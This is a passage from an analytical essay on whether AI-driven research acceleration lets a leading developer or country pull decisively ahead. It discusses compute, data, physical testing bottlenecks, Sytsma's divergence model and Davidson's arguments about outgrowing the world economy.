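Hardware has also been improving faster for thinking than for experiments. Raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. If experiments depend mainly on raw capacity, new chips make thinking about 1.8 times as plentiful relative to experiments each year, even without better algorithms, and developers would reach their speed ceilings sooner.

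### Three feedback loops

AI could help relieve the chip shortage as well as improve software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and other software, which makes the next AI better. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same factories make more powerful chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories, along with the mines and transport that supply them.

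| Loop | Main delay | Chance it could sustain acceleration by itself | Possible growth in effective compute before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt fabs and make chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build fabs | 80% | 10⁵-fold on Earth |

The chances rise to about 75% if the two technology loops work together and 90% if all three do. Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

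The slower loops are more likely to sustain acceleration because their returns are higher. Each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has historically produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, though the return from doubling only the thinking would be lower. In chip production, if robots can build factories and more robots, doubling the number of robots would double what they can build, and improving the robots would increase it further. Scarce raw materials could hold this back, but innovation has so far more than made up for such scarcity.

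The delays affect how far a leader gets before a follower begins. A leader six months ahead has time to train two new generations of models, each using discoveries made with the one before, but not to build a fab. If both developers start a three-year fab project when they reach the same level of AI, the follower breaks ground long before the leader's fab has produced a chip. The leader's fab would still open six months earlier, but the leader would not have completed the feedback loop even once before the follower started building.

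A leader can keep software improvements to itself more easily than chip improvements. Most AI developers do not make their own chips, so a developer whose AI finds a better chip design needs a manufacturer to produce it, and the manufacturer can sell better chips to rivals as well. Google has more control because it designs its own chips, but it also rents computing power to competitors.

Each loop would favour different countries. Forethought expects an explosion driven by software alone to happen first in the United States and to concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms. If progress also needs better chip technology, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain influence through their place in the supply chain. If it needs far more factories, China and the Gulf states have an advantage because of their strong industrial base and more permissive regulation.

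The leader could therefore change partway through. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software improves rapidly until effective compute has grown about a thousandfold, and then slows down. Further progress then depends on better chips and more fabs. A software leader would have a large advantage at that point, but a rival that could build factories faster would have years to overtake it.

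### Who has the chips

A worldwide shortage of chips slows every developer, but it does not by itself bring them closer together. Suppose σ is below 1 and thinking is abundant. Halving every developer's experimental compute then halves their research speeds, so the long-run ratios between developers stay the same. If only the follower's compute halves, for instance because of export controls, the long-run gap grows by a factor of 2^r, where r is the return to research. The gap doubles if r is 1 and grows eightfold if r is 3. Scarcity therefore equalises developers only if they have similar access to chips.

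Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most, which Epoch AI attributes to the chips Google designs itself.

However, chip ownership is a poor guide to how much compute AI developers can use. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI, while Google rents out or uses elsewhere much of the compute that its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, might want. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute together had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory together had roughly 15% of the world total, assuming, as a rough first guess, that each used half of its parent company's chips.

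That leaves less than 35% for the other three developers, or at most about 12% each on average, compared with 7 or 8% for Google DeepMind and Meta. If no developer's share differs much from these averages, scarce chips would keep the five at similar research speeds. Even so, if the return to research were 3, a developer with 1.6 times a rival's experimental compute would eventually have slightly more than four times the rival's algorithmic efficiency. Any of the five could also gain on the others without waiting for new fabs, by renting from the half of the world's compute that none of them uses.

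Scarcity does much less to narrow the gap between the United States and China. The five American companies hold 71%, which leaves 29% for all other owners, including smaller American ones. Chinese companies can therefore own at most two-fifths as much as those five, and probably own much less. Epoch AI's data include Huawei's chips but do not cover every owner.

If experimental compute were split between the United States and China in the same way as chip ownership, the United States would have at least 2.4 times as much as China. If no knowledge passed between them, the long-run gap ratio would be at least 2.4 with a return to research of 1, and about 15 with a return of 3. Chinese developers could narrow the difference in compute by renting chips abroad for as long as American rules allowed it. To close it with chips made at home, China would have to expand its fabs faster than the rest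 of the industry does, and each new fab takes years to build.

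## Data and tests in the physical world

A developer with plenty of chips can still run out of training data. Training starts with text, and people write new text far more slowly than developers add chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Developers can extend the supply by filtering it better, generating synthetic text with existing models, or paying experts to write more.

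It is harder to train models in skills that people learn only on the job. A model can attempt a million programming exercises in a day because a computer can check each answer immediately. Nobody can judge a sales strategy or a new factory schedule until a firm has tried it and seen the results. That may take months, and the firm often doesn't share what it learned.

Developers partly get around this by building environments where models can practise. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) describes near-perfect copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb, where models learn to complete tasks. Developers also pay doctors, PhDs and other experts billions of dollars to write questions and worked answers. Millidge thinks the need for so much hand-made material means that current models still lack a core ability to learn, and therefore now expects general AI slightly later.

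Leading and trailing developers can train on the same public web text, so a shortage of it slows both. But data from real use goes to whichever developer has the customers, so it can widen a lead.

### Better algorithms or better data

Researchers usually count any improvement that compute cannot explain as algorithmic progress. Millidge argues that much of this is progress in data. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has practically the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference to larger training sets that match the tested skills much more closely. He admits he has no detailed evidence, but proposes training an old and a new design, each on both old and new data with equal compute, to see where the gains come from. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer, because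 better data is part of it.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment that trained small models on different combinations of model design and text collection, using one published design and one public collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. Over the whole period, newer data cut the compute needed for a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together multiplied efficiency by 1.57 each year, or by about 15 over six years. This is less than the factor of 44 obtained by multiplying the two separate gains, so the gains partly overlap.

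On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the two gains combined. If that were also true at the frontier, a threefold yearly improvement in efficiency would drop to about 1.5-fold if data stopped improving. Dividing this slower growth by the same growth in research effort, as Cunningham and colleagues do, would give a return to research of about 0.35 instead of 1. A leader with three times the follower's experimental compute would then be 1.5 times as efficient instead of 3 times.

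Results may well differ for frontier models. The largest models in the experiment used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than a run of 10²⁶. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so they benefit most from filtering. According to the write-up, new designs also mattered mainly because they kept very large training runs stable, which a test on small models cannot detect.

The opposing view is that data will not run short because algorithms will make better use of it. If a new algorithm lets a model learn as much from one page as its predecessor learned from two, the stock of text has in effect doubled. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this view to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fits a statistical model to more than 200 language models. However, Erdil and Besiroglu found in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) that new algorithms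 for image recognition mostly saved compute, not data.

Both sides could be right about language models, since better data may have produced most of the past gains while better algorithms also reduced the need for new text. The room for further improvement depends on the kind of data. Most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from the same web crawl, and filtering can't keep improving a fixed dataset forever. Cunningham and colleagues also consider filtering a one-time boost, but they think the supply of data for later training stages could grow more easily, since AI systems could help design the practice tasks. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has noted that automated researchers could also test changes to training data by training models on different versions. Data therefore seems to limit progress less on skills that a computer can grade than on other skills.

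### Narrow and broad capabilities

AI may quickly get better at improving algorithms while its skills for other work barely improve. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating narrow capability (C₁), which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability (C₂), which produces economic value. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term.

Let ε(X, Y) be the percentage by which X rises when Y rises by 1%, and let Ȧ be the speed at which algorithmic efficiency increases, written dA/dt earlier. Algorithmic progress keeps accelerating if

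ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) > 1

The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on the speed of new ones, and the product is the strength of the feedback loop. Broad capability does not appear in the formula, so the loop can run without it.

Broad capability accelerates too only if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C₁) × ε(C₁, A) + d log ε(C₂, A)/d log A > 1

Cunningham and colleagues call the added term a superelasticity. It measures how the benefit of algorithms for broad skills changes as algorithms improve. The term is negative if each gain in algorithms helps broad skills less than the one before, perhaps because those skills need data from real use.

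Suppose the first two terms add up to 1.2 and the superelasticity is −0.5, for a total of 0.7. Growth in algorithmic efficiency then speeds up while growth in broad capability slows down. Once algorithmic efficiency has risen a hundredfold, it is growing 2.5 times as fast as it was at the start, and broad capability is growing a quarter as fast as it was. If a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raised broad capability by 1% at first, that hundredfold gain raises broad capability only sixfold. Broad capability can never grow more than 7.4-fold, however good the algorithms become. A leader with 100 times the algorithmic efficiency of a follower still at the starting point would have only six times its broad capability.

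Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the superelasticity for AI capability in general is close to zero. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude. But most benchmark questions have checkable answers, so the index is weaker evidence about skills like judgement, which may lag.

Narrow and broad progress are also harder to separate in practice. Mathematics and most programming would probably advance along with narrow capability. A narrow system might discover how to learn from very few examples while in use, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

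### What physical tests take

AI developers face a further limit on any skill that involves physical things, because somebody has to build the thing and test it. Cells take days to grow, and metal takes time to fatigue. Trials use up patients, animals and prototypes, and a regulator or a military customer has to approve the result.

Ruling out rare failures takes an especially large number of tests. To show with 95% confidence that a device fails less than once in 1,000 uses, engineers need about 3,000 uses without a failure. For a limit of once in 100,000, they need about 300,000. More thinking reduces these numbers only if engineers understand the device well enough to rule out some failures in advance.

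#### A new drug

In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published typical times and success rates for each stage of drug development. The table combines their three discovery stages into one.

| Stage | Years | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a compound | 4.5 | 51% |
| Preclinical tests, including animals | 1 | 69% |
| Phase I: safety in a few people | 1.5 | 54% |
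| Phase II: first signs that it works | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase III: large trials | 2.5 | 70% |
| Approval and launch | 1.5 | 91% |

Developing a drug takes 13.5 years. If AI made the discovery stage instantaneous and changed nothing else, development would take 9 years, making it 1.5 times as fast. This overstates the speedup, because chemists have to make compounds and test them in the laboratory during discovery. If that work takes half of the stage and AI makes the rest instantaneous, development takes 2.25 years less and is 1.2 times as fast.

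Better thinking could make physical tests more productive by raising their chances of success. Only about 12% of the drugs that enter human trials reach the market, so companies try eight or nine for each success. If AI could identify most of the failures beforehand, the same number of trials would produce several times as many drugs, though each drug would still spend years in trials.

#### A fighter aircraft

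Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 in October 2001 and first flew the aircraft about 5 years later, in December 2006. It finished the development flight tests in April 2018, after about 11 more years and more than 9,200 flights.

Instant design would have cut the programme from 16.5 years to about 13, a speed-up of 1.2, assuming that building the first aircraft still took two years. If all the work before the first flight, including construction, had taken no time, the speed-up would have been 1.5.

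Instant thinking would probably have shortened the testing too. Ten aircraft flying every other day could make 9,200 flights in five years. Some of the other six years of testing went on correcting faults and rewriting software, which AI could do faster. With two years to build the first aircraft and five to fly the tests, the programme would have taken seven years, finishing 2.3 times as fast as it did. This estimate also assumes every correction worked the first time.

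In both examples, as with a new fab, a leader that starts six months ahead of a follower also finishes about six months ahead, if the tests take equally long. Progress in the leader's AI during those years does little to speed up a test already under way. It could give the leader better designs to test next, but the leader would have to wait for those tests too.

### Scientists with more ideas than tests

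Scientists already report this kind of imbalance. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of that time into more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years toward later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. Among those who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. The participants came from online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented. A growing backlog of untested hypotheses does not mean that discovery has slowed, because scientists with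 more hypotheses to choose from can test the best ones.

AI use is still concentrated in desk work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages that academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Even so, 98% of the scientists who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

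#### Proteins from a general-purpose model

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described a laboratory test of how far general reasoning can go in biology. GPT-6.2 designed small proteins to attach to five human proteins, several of which matter in cancer or inflammation. Specialised models then supplied amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. Onava, a partner company, tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) showed signs of binding to their targets (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*).

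The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a success rate of 19%, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). GPT-6 did better at redesigning existing molecules. In one test, it rewrote the parts of six small antibodies that bind their target, and 128 of the 182 new versions still bound it.

If 11% of protein designs bind their targets, raising that rate further would save little time. When each design has an independent 11% chance, testing 20 of them gives a 90% chance that at least one binds. At a rate of 1%, the same confidence would take about 230 designs. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, also notes that current methods need only tens of designs for many targets. A laboratory can test 20 designs at once, so a perfect designer would save it money but hardly any time. Binding is also only an early step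 in finding a drug. Researchers must still find out whether a protein that binds is safe and effective in people, which takes years.

### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

AI has advanced quickly in mathematics, where there is no such wait. In mid-2025, AI systems matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By late 2026 they were superhuman at solving open problems, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem of all.

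In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given its model. The computing cost per result was small, at very roughly $100 to $1,000 by the estimate in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs.

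Mathematicians can find such errors in days, whereas a drug company may learn of a mistake only after years of trials.

AI research falls between mathematics and medicine in how easily ideas can be tested. A developer can test a new algorithm on chips within hours or weeks, without a patient or a prototype, but the test costs far more than checking a proof. Fast progress in mathematics therefore makes a narrow acceleration more believable, but it is weaker evidence about broad capability. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use so far for any of OpenAI's 372 results, although he has no doubt that some of the ideas would prove useful once people understood them.

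### How far thinking can replace trials

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to speed up even the slow sciences a great deal. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggested studying the "marginal returns to intelligence" by asking, in a passage that Jones quotes, "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" In Jones's model, if machines take up 10% of a research budget, making them 1% more productive speeds up progress by 0.1%, and by less as the machines improve.

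Amodei accepts that slow experiments, missing data and regulation limit what intelligence can do, but he still thinks AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. A few broad discoveries, such as gene editing, drive much of the field, and he thinks many more capable researchers could make such discoveries far more often. He also argues that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work. A drug with twice the effect does need only about a quarter as many patients to show that it works. His estimate of roughly tenfold faster progress is compatible with the much smaller speed-ups calculated above, because a field can make many more discoveries a year even if each drug still takes years to test.

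Reorganising trials can also make them much faster. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genome, and American regulators authorised it 11 months later. Companies overlapped the trial phases, governments paid for production before the results were in, and the virus was spreading so fast that a trial with 30,000 volunteers soon had enough infections to compare the vaccinated and placebo groups. Years of earlier research on similar vaccines also helped. Making and testing the vaccine took almost all of the 11 months, so faster design would have saved at most two days.

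#### Simulation

Simulation can replace a test when researchers already have enough data to trust it. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which saves months of laboratory work, but it learned from about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had determined over half a century. The United States maintained its nuclear weapons for more than three decades after 1992 without exploding one. It relied heavily on simulations, which it could check against data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions. Simulation can therefore preserve a lead that rests on old tests, because a rival with equally good AI but no such records could not trust its own simulations as much.

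The data needed to build a good simulation of a complex experiment is often missing, as Hall notes. Developers would then have to run many physical tests before they could rely on simulation instead.

#### Parallel tests and better experiments

If a project needs n rounds of testing, and each round takes time t for testing and time d for thinking, the total time is n × (t + d). Instant thinking removes only d. Six rounds, each with two weeks of testing and two weeks of thinking, take 24 weeks, and instant thinking cuts this to 12. If the laboratory can also combine the six rounds into two larger ones that still take two weeks each, the project takes 4 weeks.

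OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* describes a project organised this way. GPT-5 designed batches of experiments, a robotic laboratory at the company Ginkgo Bioworks ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next batch. *OpenAI's GPT-5 autonomously ran 36,000 protein synthesis experiments* (Buntz, 2026) reports that they completed the 36,000 experiments in six rounds. Two of the 480 test plates had fundamental design flaws, but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* notes that the work covered one protein and one production system. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that laboratories can so far automate some chemistry experiments and little else, and that work with animals is much harder.

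Better thinking also helps researchers choose which tests to run. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) recommends weighing each test's cost and plausibility against how much uncertainty it would remove. A test that can only succeed or fail is most informative when both results are equally likely, which limits the gain from choosing better. OpenAI's protein designs had an 11% success rate. At that rate, each test yields about half the maximum information, so a better choice of designs could at most double what a test reveals about binding. Tests that measure many things at once can reveal much more.

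More laboratories and better designs cannot make a slow outcome appear sooner. A trial of whether a drug prevents dementia over five years takes at least five years. Researchers could finish sooner if a blood test after six months reliably predicted who would develop the disease, but they would first have to follow patients for years to establish that it did. AI might find such a predictor in records that hospitals already hold. If no such records exist, the first developer to need them has to wait while they are collected, and a follower that starts collecting at the same time will have them just as soon.

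## When the leader reinvests in the scarce input

The bounds so far hold for a given ratio of the leader's experimental compute to the trailing developer's. If the leader keeps raising that ratio by spending its AI revenue on chips, the gap may never stabilize.

### How strong the money loop must be

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research in each sector helps research in the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth keeps accelerating if these technological and economic loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to AI. As before, ε(X, Y) is the percentage by which X rises when Y rises by 1%. Progress accelerates if these terms add up to more than 1:

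- the software loop, ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) / (1 − ε(Ȧ, A))
- the loop through training compute and data, ε(Y, C) × [ε(C, T) + ε(C, D)]
- the loop through research compute, ε(Y, C) × ε(C, A) × [ε(Ȧ, E) + ε(Ȧ, K)] / (1 − ε(Ȧ, A))

Y is a country's output or a single developer's revenue, C is capability, T is training compute, D is data, E is experimental compute, and K is the compute that runs AI researchers. The condition assumes that investment in each input grows in proportion to Y.

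Suppose σ is below 1 and thinking is abundant, which is the case where scarce experiments bounded the gap. More capable or more numerous AI researchers then no longer speed up research, so the software loop drops out. If capability is the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and data is not a constraint, the condition reduces to

ε(Y, C) × (1 + r) > 1

A developer whose acceleration stopped because of a shortage of experiments can restart it by reinvesting what it earns. For this to work, its earnings must rise by at least 41% each time it doubles its effective training compute if the return to research, r, is 1, or by at least 19% if r is 3.

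The same threshold determines whether a leader keeps its lead over a rival. If the leader has 1% more chips than the follower, it eventually has 1% more training compute and r% more algorithmic efficiency, so its capability is about (1 + r)% higher. If that brings in more than 1% extra revenue, the leader can afford a larger advantage in chips, and the ratio of its chips to the follower's grows without bound. If it brings in less, the advantage shrinks over time.

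Nobody knows which side of the threshold developers are on. Cunningham and colleagues list the response of output to capability among the quantities researchers still have to estimate. This response may well be larger for a company than for a country, since customers can switch to the best model, while most of a country's output does not yet depend on AI.

Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation in which AI automates all software research and 5% of research in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The result is about growth in general, not directly about rivals.

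### A model of two rivals

In a model published by RAND, Sytsma follows the gaps between a leading and a trailing group of countries to study when an early lead becomes a decisive economic advantage. At that point, economic feedback widens the lead until the follower cannot restore balance. This can happen even if the follower's AI is nearly as good. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost, but Sytsma points out that such efficiency gains do not close a gap in hardware.

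The model tracks the gap in technology quality, Δx, the gap in how widely each side uses AI, Δz, and the gap in hardware capacity, Δh. All gaps are natural logarithms of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0 means parity and 0.69 means a ratio of 2. A dot marks the change per year:

Δẋ = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

Δż = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

Δḣ = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

Several of these letters had other meanings in the growth law and the CES function. Here they mean:

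| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning from use: deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Better technology leads to wider deployment | 0 to 1 |
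| μ | Income pays for hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | Strength of the hardware throttle | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |

A negative λ means a gap shrinks, for example through imitation. At a λx of −0.14, the technology gap halves in about five years if nothing else acts on it. A positive λx means a lead in technology helps the leader extend it, as in an intelligence explosion.

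The throttle, τ, slows deployment when the leader's advantage in deployment exceeds its advantage in hardware. From then on, the leader learns only from the AI systems it has the hardware to run. This is a rough way to represent scarcity, because the model uses only ratios, not the amount of hardware each side has. Two rivals with equal and ample hardware would count as constrained as soon as one deployed more AI than the other.

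The last part of the feedback loop is the income gap, Δy. If investment in ordinary capital such as factories adjusts quickly, Δy is the sum of the technology and deployment gaps. When hardware is scarce, the hardware gap replaces the deployment gap in this sum.

### Two ways to diverge

Once the head start has faded, the feedbacks alone decide what happens to the gaps. If hardware is plentiful, they widen without limit when

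β·ρ > λx·λz

The left side is the strength of a loop in which deployment improves technology and better technology increases deployment. The right side combines the forces that close the two gaps. Both λs are normally negative, so their product is positive. If λx is positive, the right side is negative and the gaps always diverge.

If hardware is scarce, the condition becomes

β·μ > λx·(λh + μ)

The leader now widens its lead by spending income on hardware, which lets it deploy more AI and learn more from it. On the right-hand side, μ offsets part of λh because extra hardware also raises the income that pays for more hardware. A hardware shortage can therefore become a barrier to rivals, since the richer developer can relieve its own shortage faster.

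Sytsma's "stable gap" scenario sets all three λs at −0.15, β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4 and μ at 0.05. With plentiful hardware, β·ρ (0.08) exceeds λx·λz (0.0225), so the gaps widen. Their logarithms grow about 13% a year, which would turn a ratio of 2 into about 4 after five years and 14 after ten. But deployment pulls ahead of hardware, and the throttle takes effect. β·μ (0.010) is then less than (−0.15) × (−0.15 + 0.05), which is 0.015, so the gaps close slowly. A ratio of 4 takes about 32 years to fall to 2.

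If the leader puts more of its income into hardware, the outcome flips again, and the gaps diverge once μ exceeds about 0.064. At 0.1, the top of Sytsma's range, they grow by 5% a year in logarithms and double in 14 years. Slow investment in ordinary capital would only delay this, because the gaps still diverge under the same inequality, as Sytsma's appendix shows.

### What the simulations found

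Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and with fast or slow adjustment of ordinary capital. For each run, he drew the parameters independently and at random from the chosen ranges. The main benchmark was a 100-fold income gap within 20 years. A leader that starts level with the follower has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach it.

About half of the runs, 2,024, reached that benchmark. Another 28% were diverging more slowly, with the leader's income after 20 years averaging only 1.3 times the follower's. The remaining 21% were converging. With fast capital adjustment, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share reaching a 100-fold gap from 46% to 62%. The share that diverged hardly changed, because it depends on the feedbacks and not on the initial lead.

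| Driver | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap | Typical time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing technology (λx above 0) | 1,942 | About 10 years |
| Reinvestment in hardware | 80 | About 14.5 years for both of these drivers together |
| Deployment and learning alone | 2 | |

These numbers depend heavily on the ranges sampled. λx is positive across five-eighths of its range, so the choice of range guaranteed that about 2,500 of the runs would diverge. Of the other 1,500 or so, only 82 reached a 100-fold gap. If Sytsma had sampled only negative values of λx, the share of extreme outcomes would have been about 5% instead of 50%.

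The upper limit of 0.50 for λx is also higher than the reasoning behind it supports. Sytsma assumes that software efficiency doubles every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year, and that automation makes this four times as fast. Half of the extra progress counts toward technology quality, and the leader keeps a quarter of that as a lasting advantage, which gives about 0.5 a year. But this is the speed at which the leader pulls away, whereas λx multiplies the existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader is 2.7 times as advanced as the follower. From that starting point, pulling away at a constant 0.5 a year would give a ratio of about 400 after ten years, while a λx of 0.5 would give a ratio with 65 digits.

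In the model, scarce hardware restricts deployment but not research. Sytsma leaves out any direct effect of hardware on technology to keep the model simple, so a positive λx keeps widening the gap no matter how few chips the leader has for experiments. With a σ below 1, the software loop would weaken as thinking became abundant. The 1,942 runs show what would follow from an intelligence explosion in which experiments are never scarce, but they are not evidence that one would occur.

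In Sytsma's ranges, about 86% of the runs with a negative λx meet the condition for divergence when hardware is plentiful, but slightly less than half meet the condition for divergence when it is scarce. Scarce hardware therefore limits leads in the model, and reinvestment accounts for nearly all the extreme gaps that remain.

### Very large or unlimited

Divergence is unlimited in the model partly because the equations are linear. The forces that close a gap are a fixed percentage of it, however large it becomes. A follower that is far behind has more to copy, so that percentage might well rise as the gap grows. Sytsma notes in a footnote that this would make divergence less common and turn an unlimited gap into a very large but finite one.

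The size of the eventual gap depends on how quickly catch-up strengthens as the gap widens. Suppose the gap, measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the leader's technology level and the follower's, grows by 0.10 a year when it is small, and each additional unit lowers that growth by 0.02 a year. The gap settles at 5 units, where the leader's technology level is about 150 times the follower's. If each unit instead lowers growth by 0.05 a year, the gap settles at 2 units, a ratio of about 7.4. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, so a "very large" gap could mean either result.

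The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this with a CES function for the effective labour each person in the economy commands:

(1 + D^k)^(1/k), where k = (σ − 1)/σ

D is the amount of AI labour per person, measured in human workers, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between human and AI labour. Suppose D is 100 for the leader and 10 for the follower. With perfect substitution, the leader has 9.2 times as much effective labour as the follower. If σ is 2, it has 7.0 times as much, and if σ is 0.5, only 1.09 times.

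Sytsma concludes that imperfect substitution weakens the feedbacks while people still matter to production, but not once AI does most of the work. The formula supports this only when σ is above 1. Below 1, the benefit of extra AI labour shrinks toward zero as AI becomes abundant, so additional hardware adds almost nothing to income directly. The condition for divergence with scarce hardware then becomes β·μ > λx·λh. In the example where μ was 0.1, the left side is 0.020 and the right side is 0.0225, so the gaps close. A leader could still diverge if it learned enough from deployment, which agrees with Sytsma's more cautious claim that imperfect substitution does not necessarily prevent a decisive economic advantage.

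### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In a Forethought essay, Davidson applies the same reasoning to whole economies. If AI and robots can do all work, a country can spend its output on making more labour, which then produces more output. Growth would then accelerate, and a country with a larger economy would grow faster than a smaller one. Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth that much, and Davidson calls the idea speculative.

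Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest. Countries that trade grow as one economy, so if the leader had a quarter of world output, the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter today, and more than half together with its allies. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain's share of world output grew eightfold, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States alone to about 70%.

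In Davidson's equation, an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its output, so a majority share of world output soon becomes overwhelming. An alliance that starts with 60% has 86% by the time its economy has grown tenfold, and 98% once it has grown a hundredfold.

But no country makes everything it needs. Chip production depends on firms in many countries, and a country that cut itself off would have to rebuild much of that expertise. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might reduce everyone's output to a third. If the economy were doubling every few weeks, growth would soon make up this loss, and the leader could use the threat of a break to bargain for better terms. The loss would be much harder to accept if doubling took years.

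Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. AI is most valuable when companies combine it with factories, workers and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, so German firms, for instance, would build new kinds of robots in German factories. The American government would have to forbid many profitable sales to prevent this. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to block diffusion. An alliance that wanted to exclude authoritarian rivals might make such an effort, as might a small group that had seized power.

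Other countries might also hesitate to join such an alliance because, once it had outgrown everyone else, a majority of its members could band together and outgrow the remaining members. A shared ideology or credible promises might overcome this fear.

A leader could make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would keep its advantage even after others had copied its technology. Davidson is unsure whether a country could claim a share of these resources much larger than its share of world output.

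#### A single company

A company would find it harder to outgrow the world, but Davidson considers it surprisingly plausible. The company would first need to monopolize the best AI, perhaps by using an early lead to buy most of the world's AI chips. It would then need to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up.

The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital, far too much for any company to buy. Davidson supposes a company acquires $1 trillion of machines that can build copies of themselves. If they double every month, they are worth $512 trillion after nine months. But Davidson estimates that physical capital would double only about once a year soon after AI could do all human work, so the company would need more than eight years to pass $400 trillion. Davidson later judged fast doubling more likely, because AI might already have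 gone through a software explosion by then. Even so, the company would have to keep its monopoly and avoid government intervention throughout.

### What could weaken the loop

#### Rising prices

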